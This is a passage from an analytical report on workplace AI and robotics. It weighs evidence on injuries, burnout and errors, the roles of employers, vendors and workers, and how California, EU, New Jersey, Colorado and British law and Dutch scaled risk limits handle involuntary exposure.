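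An employer could produce much better evidence by introducing monitoring in randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with teams that don't have it yet. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, including only three randomised trials. All three tested AI meant to help workers, and none tested monitoring.

### Robots and the pace of work

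Robots can take over the most dangerous parts of a job and make the rest faster and more repetitive. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found both effects in warehouses, where severe injuries were 40% lower with robots and non-severe injuries were 77% higher. A severe injury here means one that causes missed work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often put a worker on lighter duties.

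Whether robots raise a warehouse's total number of injuries depends on its original mix of severe and non-severe injuries. For example, a traditional warehouse with 60 severe and 40 non-severe injuries a year would have 36 and 71 with robots, so its total would rise from 100 to 107. If it had started with 80 severe and 20 non-severe injuries, its total would fall to about 83. The total alone doesn't show whether the warehouse is safer, because a strained wrist that hurts for years can be worse than a broken finger that heals in six weeks.

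The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to the pace of work. Workers at some robotic sites reported targets two to three times as high as those at traditional sites, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Amazon Prime Day, as one would expect if speed was the cause. The same workers often described the job as less physically exhausting. This suggests a warehouse could set a lower target and still keep much of the benefit of its robots.

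Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022 than its other sites. This doesn't show that the robots were responsible, since the two kinds of site may handle different goods. Ravindran and colleagues compared changes between groups of warehouses, which better accounts for such lasting differences.

The choice of injury rate matters too. The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon's safety report highlighted improvements in lost-time injuries but left out injuries that put workers on light duty. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, calculated a light-duty injury rate of 5.1 per 100 employees at Amazon and 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report injuries under different codes. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), from a coalition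 of unions, puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its warehouse peers. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from robots or software rather than from targets that managers would have set anyway.

The record of factory robots is better, though most of these robots are simpler than today's AI. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* compared American areas with different numbers of robots. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, and the researchers valued the injuries avoided at $1.69 billion a year, EHS Today reports. But the areas with more robots also had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. If robots replaced some workers, part of the harm may have fallen on people who no longer worked in the factories and so would not appear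 in their injury logs.

IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an article by one of the researchers on the robot industry's own website, reports that growth in robot use in Europe between 2011 and 2019 was associated with a 4.3% lower rate of fatal accidents and a 3.2% lower rate of injuries. These reductions appeared only in high-tech industries, while most accidents happen in low-tech ones. They also appeared only in countries such as Germany and Austria, where works councils can do more than give advice. Like the east–west difference in stress, this pattern can't prove that worker representation made the robots safer, but it gives employers a reason to try it.

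### AI that helps

Some of the best evidence that workplace AI can make people feel better comes from studying doctors. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes a doctor would otherwise type, often in the evening. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. One scribe cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. On a work exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, scores improved by 0.32 and 0.23 points, although the smaller change could have been chance. The trial took place at a single medical centre, and exhaustion was a secondary outcome, so the researchers want larger trials to confirm the improvement.

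Another randomised trial, summarised in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points, and practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation. The evidence on mental effort is weaker. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled two studies and got a range so wide that scribes could have made the work either less or more demanding.

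When AI scribes save clinicians time, an employer can take it back by booking more patients. In a study that RheumNow describes, clinicians with scribes saw only half an extra patient a week. The study's senior author thought the time savings were too modest to fully explain the drop in burnout that other studies had found.

However, Fang and colleagues cite a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which those who used AI had 20% higher odds of burnout. Radiology software may be more tiring than a scribe, or overworked radiologists may be more likely to turn to AI, and only a trial could distinguish these explanations.

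*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Some agents got an AI assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and suggested a reply, which they could use, edit or ignore. On average they finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained most, while the top fifth got worse ratings and had more customers return. When these top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

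*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports an earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,179 support agents, which found higher productivity and lower staff turnover with an AI assistant. The assistant did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced agents. The lower turnover is encouraging, because workers who dislike a tool are more likely to leave if they can. The OECD also found less tedious work among the benefits in nearly 100 case studies of AI in manufacturing and finance.

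Most of these good results come from AI that workers could decline. Alibaba's agents could disregard every suggestion, and the doctors in the two-month trial used their scribes in only about a third of visits. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study with voluntary participation, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. A doctor can switch the scribe off for a patient who mumbles, and she might lose some of the benefit if the hospital made her use it for everyone. These results are therefore not good evidence for compulsory AI, even when the software is the same.

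### Wrong decisions, lost skill and blame

Aloisi and De Stefano warn that automated assessments can reproduce discrimination and erode professional judgement, but they give no figures. Wrong decisions are harder to count than broken arms because somebody has to establish the right answer first. If two managers rescored calls the software had scored and disagreed with each other about one in ten, they could not easily tell whether the software was wrong about 3% of calls or 8%. To find discrimination by accent, the company would also need to know its agents' accents, and it may never have asked about them.

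If software makes more of the decisions about one group of workers, that group will be subject to more of its mistakes, even if it is equally accurate for everyone. In the Swedish survey, 26% of workers born outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were highly exposed to algorithmic management, compared with 7% of other workers.

Evidence that AI weakens skills is mostly indirect. Ni and colleagues cite research by Dell'Acqua in which workers often put in less effort as their AI tools improved, which he calls "falling asleep at the wheel". But workers who put in less effort may still have their skills. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the tool away after a year and compare its users with colleagues who never had it. If skills did fade, workers would bear much of the harm, because they would have less to offer other employers and would find it harder to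 leave.

Relying on a tool also affects who gets the blame when it fails. Doctors in the two-month trial reported that their scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors. Suppose a doctor signs 4,000 AI-drafted notes a year and 1% contain a serious mistake. If she catches 95% of those 40 mistakes, two get through with her signature. An investigator looking at either one will see that she could have caught it by reading more carefully. But nobody catches every mistake in 4,000 notes, and it gets harder to keep looking for them as the scribe improves.

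A fairer question is whether the hospital gave her enough time to check. If careful checking takes two minutes a note and she sees 20 patients a day, she needs 40 minutes, which is more than the 22 minutes a day the scribe saved in the 24-week trial. A hospital that expects her to check every note carefully and also see more patients leaves her responsible for errors she has no time to find.

### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

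Harms like these are easier to judge when we know who chose the system and who gains from it. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sets out a method based on three roles that Hansson had earlier developed with the philosopher Hélène Hermansson. The first step is to list everyone concerned and ask whether each person decides about the risk, benefits from it or is exposed to it. One person can have several roles. The second step is to look for troubling combinations of roles, and the third is to weigh the risks and benefits for each individual and examine how they are distributed.

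A mountaineer has all three roles, because she decides to climb, enjoys it and bears the danger. An obvious worry is a decision-maker who gains from a risk that only other people bear, because self-interest gives her little reason to reduce it. The table applies the roles to the call centre and adds hiring software and an AI scribe to cover applicants and patients.

| Party | Decides? | Benefits? | Exposed? |
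|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Buys the system and links scores to pay | Yes, through lower costs | Slightly, to complaints and resignations |
| Vendor | Decides what to test and when to update | Yes, through licence fees | Slightly, to lost contracts |
| Employee | Rarely, unless the tool is optional | Sometimes, like the 360 agents without strong accents | Yes, to lost pay, strain or blame |
| Applicant | No | Only if the software judges her more fairly than a person would | Yes, to a wrongful rejection |
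| Customer or patient | Rarely | Often, through quicker service or more attention | Yes, to bad advice or a wrong medical note |

The doctor who can choose when to use an AI scribe saves time but risks being blamed for its errors, so her position is fairly close to the mountaineer's. Her patient is more like a passenger. The director makes the decision and benefits from it, while the 40 agents with strong accents have no say and gain nothing.

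Job applicants may be in the weakest position. They have no contract with the company and no union there. An employee who loses a bonus at least knows that she lost it, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects will probably assume that someone else was better.

The vendor decides which accents to include in its tests, and a director who wants to know the error rate for Glaswegians may depend on it for the answer. Yet the vendor is easy to overlook because it never meets the agents. Identifying the roles therefore also shows who has to supply information, which a method that looked only at the employer and the employee would miss.

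### The night shift

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, 100 of them on the night shift. Every worker has the same 2% risk of injury each year, so 20 are hurt in a typical year. New robots cut these injuries from 20 to 11, by the same proportion on both shifts. But the robots' cameras work badly in dim light, which causes three new injuries a year, all on the night shift. The table shows long-run averages, so some numbers are fractions.

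| Group | Injuries before | Injuries after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 day workers | 18 | 9.9 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 100 night workers | 2 | 4.1 | 2% | 4.1% |
| All 1,000 workers | 20 | 14 | 2% | 1.4% |

The company can truthfully report that injuries fell by 30%. A night worker's risk has more than doubled.

Using the robots only by day would both prevent more harm and treat people more fairly, although these goals seem to conflict here. The day shift would have 9.9 injuries and the night shift would go back to 2, for a total of 11.9 instead of 14, and nobody would be worse off than before the robots arrived. The average also doesn't show this option, so someone who cares only about the total should want figures for each shift as much as someone who cares about fairness does.

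Sometimes the company won't have that option. If the robots need a new floor layout that the company can't change back every evening, it may have to choose between 20 injuries with the risk spread equally among workers and 14 with the risk spread unequally. It could then rotate the staff so that everyone works a tenth of their shifts at night. Each worker's yearly risk would be 1.4%, and everyone would be safer than before. But a parent who works nights because that is when her partner is home may be unable to rotate.

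The company could also miss the problem even if it tracked night-shift injuries separately. With an average of two injuries a year, the night shift would have four or more in about one year in seven by chance alone, so a manager who saw four in the robots' first year could reasonably call it bad luck. But if the vendor had sold the same robots to ten such warehouses, it could compare about 41 night-shift injuries with an expected 20, a difference too large to plausibly attribute to chance. The vendor can therefore detect the fault years before any single customer, provided that its customers share their injury records by shift.

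### Moving the cost back

Pay, insurance or liability could return some of the cost of a system's harms to the person who chose it, when she doesn't bear those harms herself. Suppose each injury again costs a worker $50,000. The extra 2.1 percentage points of risk then cost each night worker an average of $1,050 a year. The company could raise each night worker's pay by that amount, for a total of $105,000 a year across the shift.

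The evidence that wages rise with danger is too weak to assume that the company would pay night workers a bonus for the risk without a rule or a union contract. Even if it did, a fixed bonus of $1,050 would give it no reason to fix the cameras, because it would owe the same amount afterwards. A bonus that fell with the measured risk would give it a reason to fix them. With either kind of bonus, most night workers would receive $1,050 and never get hurt, while about four a year would receive the same amount and lose $50,000.

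Insurance gets more money to injured workers. Suppose workers' compensation pays $30,000 of each $50,000 loss, and the company's premiums match its workers' claims. The company pays $600,000 a year for 20 injuries before the robots and $420,000 for 14 afterwards. It therefore saves $180,000 a year in premiums from a change that doubled the night shift's risk. Workers bear the remaining $20,000 per injury, and the night shift's uninsured losses rise from $40,000 to $82,000 a year. An insurer could charge separately for each shift, but only if it knew that their risks differed.

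Liability can fall on whoever is responsible for a particular harm. In *Not Fired by a Robot*, a post on his workers' compensation blog, Gelman (2026) writes that a New Jersey bill on workplace AI, still in committee in September 2026, would make vendors jointly liable with the employers that use their tools. Under joint liability, a worker can generally recover the full sum from either one, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. This gives a vendor a reason to test, for example, a robot's cameras at night before selling it. The bill doesn't change workers' compensation law, but Gelman expects the impact assessments it requires to help injured workers prove that a software quota caused their injuries.

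Lawsuits shift the cost of harm from workers to the company only when workers bring them and win. Suppose each of the 12 wrongful bonus losses in the call centre does £10,000 of harm, but only one affected agent in ten finds out and wins compensation. The company then expects to pay £12,000 a year for £120,000 of harm. The manager's review, which costs £20,000 and prevents 8 of the 12 losses, would save the company only £8,000 in compensation. A company that considered only its own costs would skip the review, even though it would spare agents £80,000 of harm.

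If courts awarded three times the loss, the review would save the company £24,000 and be worth buying. The New Jersey bill would allow something close to this, with damages of up to 200% on top of back pay. But larger awards can encourage weak claims and make employers avoid software that would help most of their staff. Telling agents how often the software is wrong about people like them would lead more of them to claim, and the awards could then be smaller.

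### Harms nobody records

None of these methods works for a harm that leaves no record. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 69% had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion caused by the job, and 34% had done so three or more times (Fortune, 2023). The survey was online, and workers in pain may have been more likely to answer. But a worker who takes unpaid time off without telling anyone why bears the whole harm herself, and her employer's injury rate doesn't change.

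Some harms from workplace AI are hard to notice or trace. An exhausted agent may blame her age or her children's sleep rather than the AI system she works with. Workers don't notice that a skill has faded until they need it. Staff surveys don't include applicants who were wrongly rejected. A medical record may contain a mistake, but if the AI scribe's first draft wasn't saved, nobody can tell whether the scribe or the doctor made it.

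Surveys of current staff also miss the people a system has harmed most if those people have quit. Suppose monitoring makes 20 of the 400 agents ill and 15 of them leave within a year. A survey of the original agents who remain would find five ill people among 385, or 1.3%, when the true figure was 5%. The director may not want to know the true figure, but the company could correct the error at little cost by contacting former agents six months after they leave.

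## What do current laws require of employers that adopt AI?

Most current laws on workplace AI regulate how employers make decisions about people, and few limit how often the software may be wrong. Lawmakers can protect workers from a system they didn't choose by requiring their consent, giving them a way out (exit), or giving their representatives a say (voice). They can also limit the harm the system may do, or ban it. In practice, they rely most on notice and human review, which can help a worker challenge a decision but let the employer keep using the software.

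### The Californian veto

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required employers to notify workers before using software for employment decisions and barred them from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on the software's output alone. Workers could also have requested the data behind such decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October.

Newsom agreed that employers could harm workers with this technology. But in his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the bill would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" without dealing with specific abuses. He also opposed its ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, since ratings can help an employer reward good staff. And he wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy rules worked before adding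 another law.

Employers and their allies had similar complaints. State senator Choi (2025) wrote that SB 7 was broad enough to cover spreadsheets and would lead to confusion and lawsuits for small businesses. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for stopping a "sweeping approach". California had already finalised two sets of AI regulations that year, and National Law Review described the state's rules as overlapping and sometimes inconsistent.

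Choi's point is a good objection to requiring advance notice. A café that plans its shifts on a spreadsheet would have to work out whether the rule covered the spreadsheet, and perhaps notify everyone, even if nobody had a complaint. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies only when the café relies on software to dismiss someone, which it may never do.

### What SB 947 requires

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, wanted to stop what he calls "robo bosses". *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that McNerney's office pointed to people whom employers had mistakenly fired because of such software. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, 2026) described the bill as the first of its kind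 in the United States.

SB 947 addresses two of the objections in the veto. It requires no notice before an employer starts using software, and it lets employers take customer reviews into account. It doesn't address the third, because when Newsom signed the bill it was too early to know how well the privacy rules on automated decisions worked. Employers have until January 2027 to comply with those rules.

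Suppose the call centre were in California and the director wanted to dismiss Colin, the agent with ten years' service, after six months of low rankings. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), she couldn't rely on the rankings alone. If they were her main reason, she would need a person to corroborate the decision with evidence such as a supervisor's evaluation, Colin's personnel file or his work. If that person found the rankings inaccurate or misleading, or couldn't confirm them, the company couldn't use them to dismiss him.

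If the company did dismiss Colin, it would have to tell him in a separate, plain-language notice that it had relied mainly on software, that a person had checked the decision, and whom he could contact. He could then request a description of the data about him that the software had used.

A careful reviewer who listened to Colin's calls might save his job. But the act also allows her to corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the ranking. If the software misheard his accent and she reads only its transcripts, she may confirm the mistake.

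The word "primarily" leaves room for argument too. Suppose a manager dismisses four agents a year and picks all of them from the 40 that the software ranks lowest. He may believe that he made the decision, even though the software's ranking had already excluded the other 360 agents from consideration. The act partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the authorities show that the company used an automated system to make the decision, the company has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules.

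The act may not help the 12 agents who wrongly lose a bonus each year. It requires a human check only for discipline and dismissal, and it doesn't define discipline. The company would probably argue that a monthly bonus is part of an agent's pay, so losing it isn't discipline.

SB 947 also bans employers from using an automated system to infer a protected status, such as an employee's religion or disability, or to break employment or civil rights law. Employers also may not punish workers because a system predicts they will exercise their legal rights. If the software predicted which agents were likely to join a union, the company couldn't move those agents to worse shifts, however accurate the predictions were.

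### How the bill became narrower

Earlier versions of SB 947 would have protected more people. At first, the bill required employers to give notice whenever software helped them make a disciplinary decision, even if it was not the main basis. Workers could have obtained a copy of the data from the last 12 months that the system had mainly used, and could have sued for damages themselves. Amendments replaced the copy with a description and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They also dropped the requirement for a human check on deactivations, in which an app shuts a gig worker out of her account.

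The basic penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a company dismisses ten agents in a year based on the software's output, with no human check and no notice, and the state counts two violations for each dismissal. The penalties would total $10,000, although, as with lawsuits over lost bonuses, the company can expect to pay much less if most violations go unnoticed. Courts can also award punitive damages and order a company to stop the violations, so breaking the law could cost much more.

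Unions can negotiate a collective agreement that replaces the act, but the agreement must explicitly waive the act, set out pay and working conditions, and protect workers from algorithmic management. This gives unionised workers some collective voice, while other workers get a check on individual decisions but no say in whether the employer adopts the software.

Business groups still opposed SB 947. BSA (2026), the software industry's trade association, wrote to McNerney against it in August. SHRM, which represents human resources professionals, argued that several California proposals didn't fully account for how workplaces currently use AI. SHRM recommends pairing AI with human intelligence, so it seems to object to SB 947 less because a person would have to check the software than because the state would require it.

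The final text of SB 947 includes a concession on overlapping rules, perhaps in response to the complaint about them. An employer that gives the notices required by the bill doesn't also have to follow substantially similar notice rules in other state laws, but the privacy rules still apply in full.

### Other Californian rules

Newsom signed several related bills on the same day. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored most of them, AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals, and SB 951 requires employers to tell workers more about layoffs that AI causes.

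Earlier in September, he had signed AB 1609, which the federation describes as requiring businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a customer's request. Those representatives have no similar right under SB 947 to insist on a human supervisor.

California's privacy rules come closer to giving her one. They apply to larger businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in important decisions, including those on pay. These businesses have to tell workers about the technology before using it on them, explain it on request, and in principle let them opt out. The rules could cover the lost bonuses, which SB 947 probably doesn't cover.

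But the opt-out has large exceptions. An employer doesn't have to offer it if workers can appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. For decisions on pay or the allocation of work, the employer can also refuse if the technology works for its intended purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The call-centre company would probably use one of these exceptions, so most agents would get an explanation or an appeal but couldn't opt out of the software.

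### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats many employment systems as high-risk, including those that filter job applications, evaluate workers' performance or influence promotion and dismissal. If the call centre were in Dublin, its scoring software would be high-risk.

The act puts most of its duties on the provider, usually the vendor, and fewer on the employer. EPRS (2026) reports that employers using a high-risk system only have to inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight. The act's text also lists some routine duties, such as following the provider's instructions and keeping the system's logs. Employers must also inform workers' representatives, but the act itself doesn't require them to negotiate.

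The provider's duties could matter more to Colin. The vendor would have to examine its data for bias and state in the instructions how accurate the software is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. This could give the director the error rate for strong accents, which she couldn't easily measure herself.

However, the act doesn't specify how low that error rate must be. It requires providers to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk "acceptable", and for employment systems the provider normally checks its own compliance. A provider might decide that a 20% risk of wrongly losing a bonus is acceptable for some workers because the average risk is only 3%. Regulators could challenge that judgement later, but the act gives them no number to compare it with.

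The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for employment systems until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. A delay would give vendors time to test properly, but it would leave workers without these protections while more employers buy the software.

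The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this as a ban on inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice but not written text. Software used in Dublin to detect irritation in an agent's voice would be illegal, while software that reached the same conclusion from a transcript would probably fall outside the ban. Sentiment analysis of voice recordings, which Pannini and Benassi found to be typical in the British call centres they studied, could therefore be illegal in Ireland.

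The act also doesn't cover some software. For example, a program that cuts the shifts of anyone who arrives late three times in a month probably doesn't count as AI, because it only applies a rule that a manager wrote. Aloisi and De Stefano identify the omission of such systems as one of the gaps that a broader law on algorithmic management should fill.

### App workers and everyone else

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, they are presumed to be employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's rules on algorithmic management as the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency.

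An EU directive on gig work requires that platform workers be able to find out which automated systems affect them, have a person review important decisions, and contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A person, not software, must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This last rule limits harm, but the directive doesn't specify how much pressure is too much.

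Platforms also have to consult workers' representatives about automated systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country generally has to pay for an expert to help those representatives.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still calling on governments to do so urgently, and the Commission repeated the request on the day itself. In practice, a rider's rights will depend on what her country has passed.

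The directive doesn't cover ordinary employees. A person must make any decision to close a Dublin courier's app account, but a call-centre agent in the same city can't use the directive to challenge how software ranks her. Couriers may need more protection because they often have less job security. But the agent may be just as unable to refuse the software, and she could lose more by leaving.

The planned Quality Jobs Act could extend some of these protections to her. In July 2026 the European Commission asked unions and employers about making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The consultation closed on 28 September. The Commission had not yet adopted a proposal at the end of November, and Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu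 hoped it would do so in early December. After that, the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text before the Act could bind any employer.

Some of the plan may not be binding either. Agence Europe reported that the act could be a single law or a package that included non-legislative measures. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the Commission's proposals "not ambitious enough" and argued that only binding legislation would bring the changes workers need. SGI Europe, which represents employers that provide public services, instead stressed dialogue between employers and unions. Aloisi and De Stefano want both a legal minimum and bargaining, with employers responsible for the software they use even when a vendor supplies it.

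### New Jersey, Colorado and Britain

New Jersey's FAIR Act bill (S4075/A4981) would go further than California's SB 947 on enforcement by making vendors jointly liable and allowing extra damages. A worker who lost $20,000 in wages could recover up to $60,000, which would give an employer a much stronger reason to check its software than California's $500 penalty does.

Colorado passed an act in 2024 that would limit harm more directly. Companies that use AI for important decisions, including decisions about jobs, would have to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system. They would also have to assess the system's impact, notify the people affected and let them appeal a bad result. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to write such a duty than as a guide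 to current Colorado law.

A duty of reasonable care could require more thorough testing from an employer that uses AI to dismiss people than from one that uses it only to suggest training courses. But it would leave employers unsure how much testing was enough. The NRC makes the same complaint about the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Colorado's duty concerns discrimination, so software that was equally inaccurate for everyone could still meet it.

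Britain regulates workplace AI more lightly, relying mainly on general employment, discrimination, safety and data protection laws rather than a dedicated statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions, although people can still contest a significant decision and ask for human intervention.

This approach avoids arguments about whether a spreadsheet counts as AI, and it can protect people well where the general law is strong. In Britain, an employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss Colin after ten years, whether it relied on software, a supervisor or both. In California, an employer can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so SB 947 protects him from an unchecked ranking but not from a manager who just wants to dismiss him.

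General law also has gaps that make little sense to agents who didn't choose the software. If the software marks Grace down for her stammer, she may have a claim for disability discrimination. An agent with a Glaswegian accent might argue that the software puts Scots at a disadvantage because of their national origin. A colleague from Liverpool could face the same error rate but would probably have no discrimination claim, because British equality law doesn't protect regional accents as such.

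### Does any law set a lower acceptable risk?

None of the enacted laws sets a maximum error rate for workplace AI, so none sets a lower one for systems that workers can't refuse. The EU's ban on emotion recognition comes closest to a stricter standard for involuntary exposure. It bars the Dublin company from using voice software to detect anger in its agents, but not in the customers they speak to. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, justify the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work. They also cite doubts about whether such software is reliable, though those doubts apply equally when it is used on customers.

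Article 7 of the AI Act also requires the Commission, when it considers adding new uses to the high-risk list, to weigh factors such as whether people can reasonably opt out of the system's results, whether they are in a weaker position than whoever uses it, and how easily someone can correct the outcome. A lack of choice can therefore help move a system into the high-risk category. That category mainly adds requirements for testing, documentation and oversight, and does not set a stricter limit on individual risk.

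California's privacy rules nearly reverse this reasoning. They give workers a right to opt out, but let an employer withhold it if the employer offers an appeal to a human. An appeal can correct a mistake, but a worker who objects to being judged by software at all still can't avoid it.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer procedures. A single error limit would be too strict for software that suggests shifts or too loose for software that helps dismiss people, and few employers know their current error rates. Procedures can also greatly reduce harm, as the manager's review of low rankings would in the call centre.

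But a law that requires only a review treats a review that prevents eight of the 12 losses the same as one that prevents none. Both companies could show an inspector that a person had looked at every case. An employer could therefore comply every year without learning, or having to disclose, that its agents with strong accents still faced a 20% risk.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it mainly relies on |
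|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 | Human review, notice after a decision and some bans; unions can negotiate a replacement |
| California, privacy rules | Finalised in 2025; compliance due by January 2027 | Notice and exit, with large exceptions |
| EU, AI Act | In force in stages; Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | Testing by vendors and human oversight; a ban on emotion recognition at work |
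| EU, Platform Work Directive | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 | Human decisions, voice and some bans, for app workers only |
| EU, Quality Jobs Act | Proposal still awaited at the end of November 2026 | Undecided; transparency and limits on monitoring under discussion |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act bill | In committee in September 2026 | Impact assessments, challenges to decisions and liability |
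| Colorado, 2024 act | Original text; start postponed in 2025 | A duty of care against discrimination, notice and appeals |
| Britain | General laws in force | Limits on unfair dismissal and discrimination; rights to contest automated decisions |

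## How could a deployment standard take involuntary exposure into account?

No enacted law on workplace AI sets a maximum error rate, so a regulator that wanted compulsory systems to be safer than optional ones would have to design the standard itself. It could lower the permitted risk, keep the same limit but ask for better evidence, or attach conditions, such as offering workers a real alternative. It could also ignore whether exposure is voluntary and regulate only the total harm.

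### Scaling the limit

Dutch engineers have a formula that makes a risk limit depend on choice. J. K. Vrijling, a civil engineer at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, when the Netherlands was working out how safe its flood defences should be. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the limit on one person's yearly risk of death as

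IR < β × 10⁻⁴

where IR is the individual risk and β is a "policy factor" that rises with voluntariness. When β is 1, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, about the risk that a young Dutch man will die in traffic.

| Activity | Voluntariness and benefit | β | Permitted risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | Voluntary, direct benefit | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | Voluntary, direct benefit | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
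| Driving a car | Neutral, direct benefit | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living behind a dike | Involuntary, some benefit | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory | Involuntary, no benefit | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A climber may therefore run 10,000 times the risk of a factory's neighbour. Other versions have a narrower range. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis that Vrijling supervised, reproduces Vrijling's 2001 chart, where β reaches at most 10. The two ends of that scale differ by a factor of 1,000, the same as Starr's.

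The formula also relies on Starr's main assumption, that accident statistics show what society has found acceptable after a long process of adjustment. And β reflects benefit as well as voluntariness. Exposure to the flood and the factory is involuntary in both cases, but the limit for the factory is ten times stricter because its neighbours get no benefit from it.

Suppose a company brings in warehouse robots that could kill someone. If the staff had volunteered to work beside them, a β of 10 would permit each worker a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year. If the company imposed the robots, but they also made the work easier, a β of 0.1 would permit 1 in 100,000. In a warehouse with 1,000 workers, that is the difference between one death a year and one a century. An engineer can convert either figure into a limit on accidents by dividing it by the chance that an accident is fatal. If one collision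 in 20 kills, the yearly chance of being hit could be as high as 1 in 50 for volunteers but only 1 in 5,000 for workers who had no choice.

The formula covers only deaths, so a regulator would need a different baseline for lost bonuses. With a baseline of 1% a year and a β of 0.1, the call centre could wrongly take a bonus from one of its 400 agents every two and a half years.

The best argument for a scaled limit is that it protects each person. TU Delft's textbook explains that individual limits exist to prevent anyone from bearing a disproportionately large risk, however much other people gain. The director could not excuse a 20% risk for the 40 agents with strong regional accents by pointing to the other 360, but she might be able to hide it by using an average. Dutch policy on industrial hazards defines individual risk as the risk to an *average* unprotected person who is always at a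 given spot. That works for an explosion, which endangers everyone nearby in much the same way. In the call centre, the risk varies so much between agents that none of them actually faces the average risk of 3%.

Low limits are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a worker's yearly risk of being killed by a robot is below 1 in 1,000, the warehouse would need about 3,000 worker-years without a death, which would take three years. For 1 in 100,000, it would need 300 years. A regulator would have to rely on calculated risks instead, and *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy, warns that for rare industrial accidents the calculations can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. The Netherlands responded by prescribing a single model, which made the results consistent but left analysts less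 room to use what they knew about a particular site. If two competent analysts can disagree by a factor of 100, the choice of analyst may affect whether a robot is approved more than making the limit ten times stricter would.

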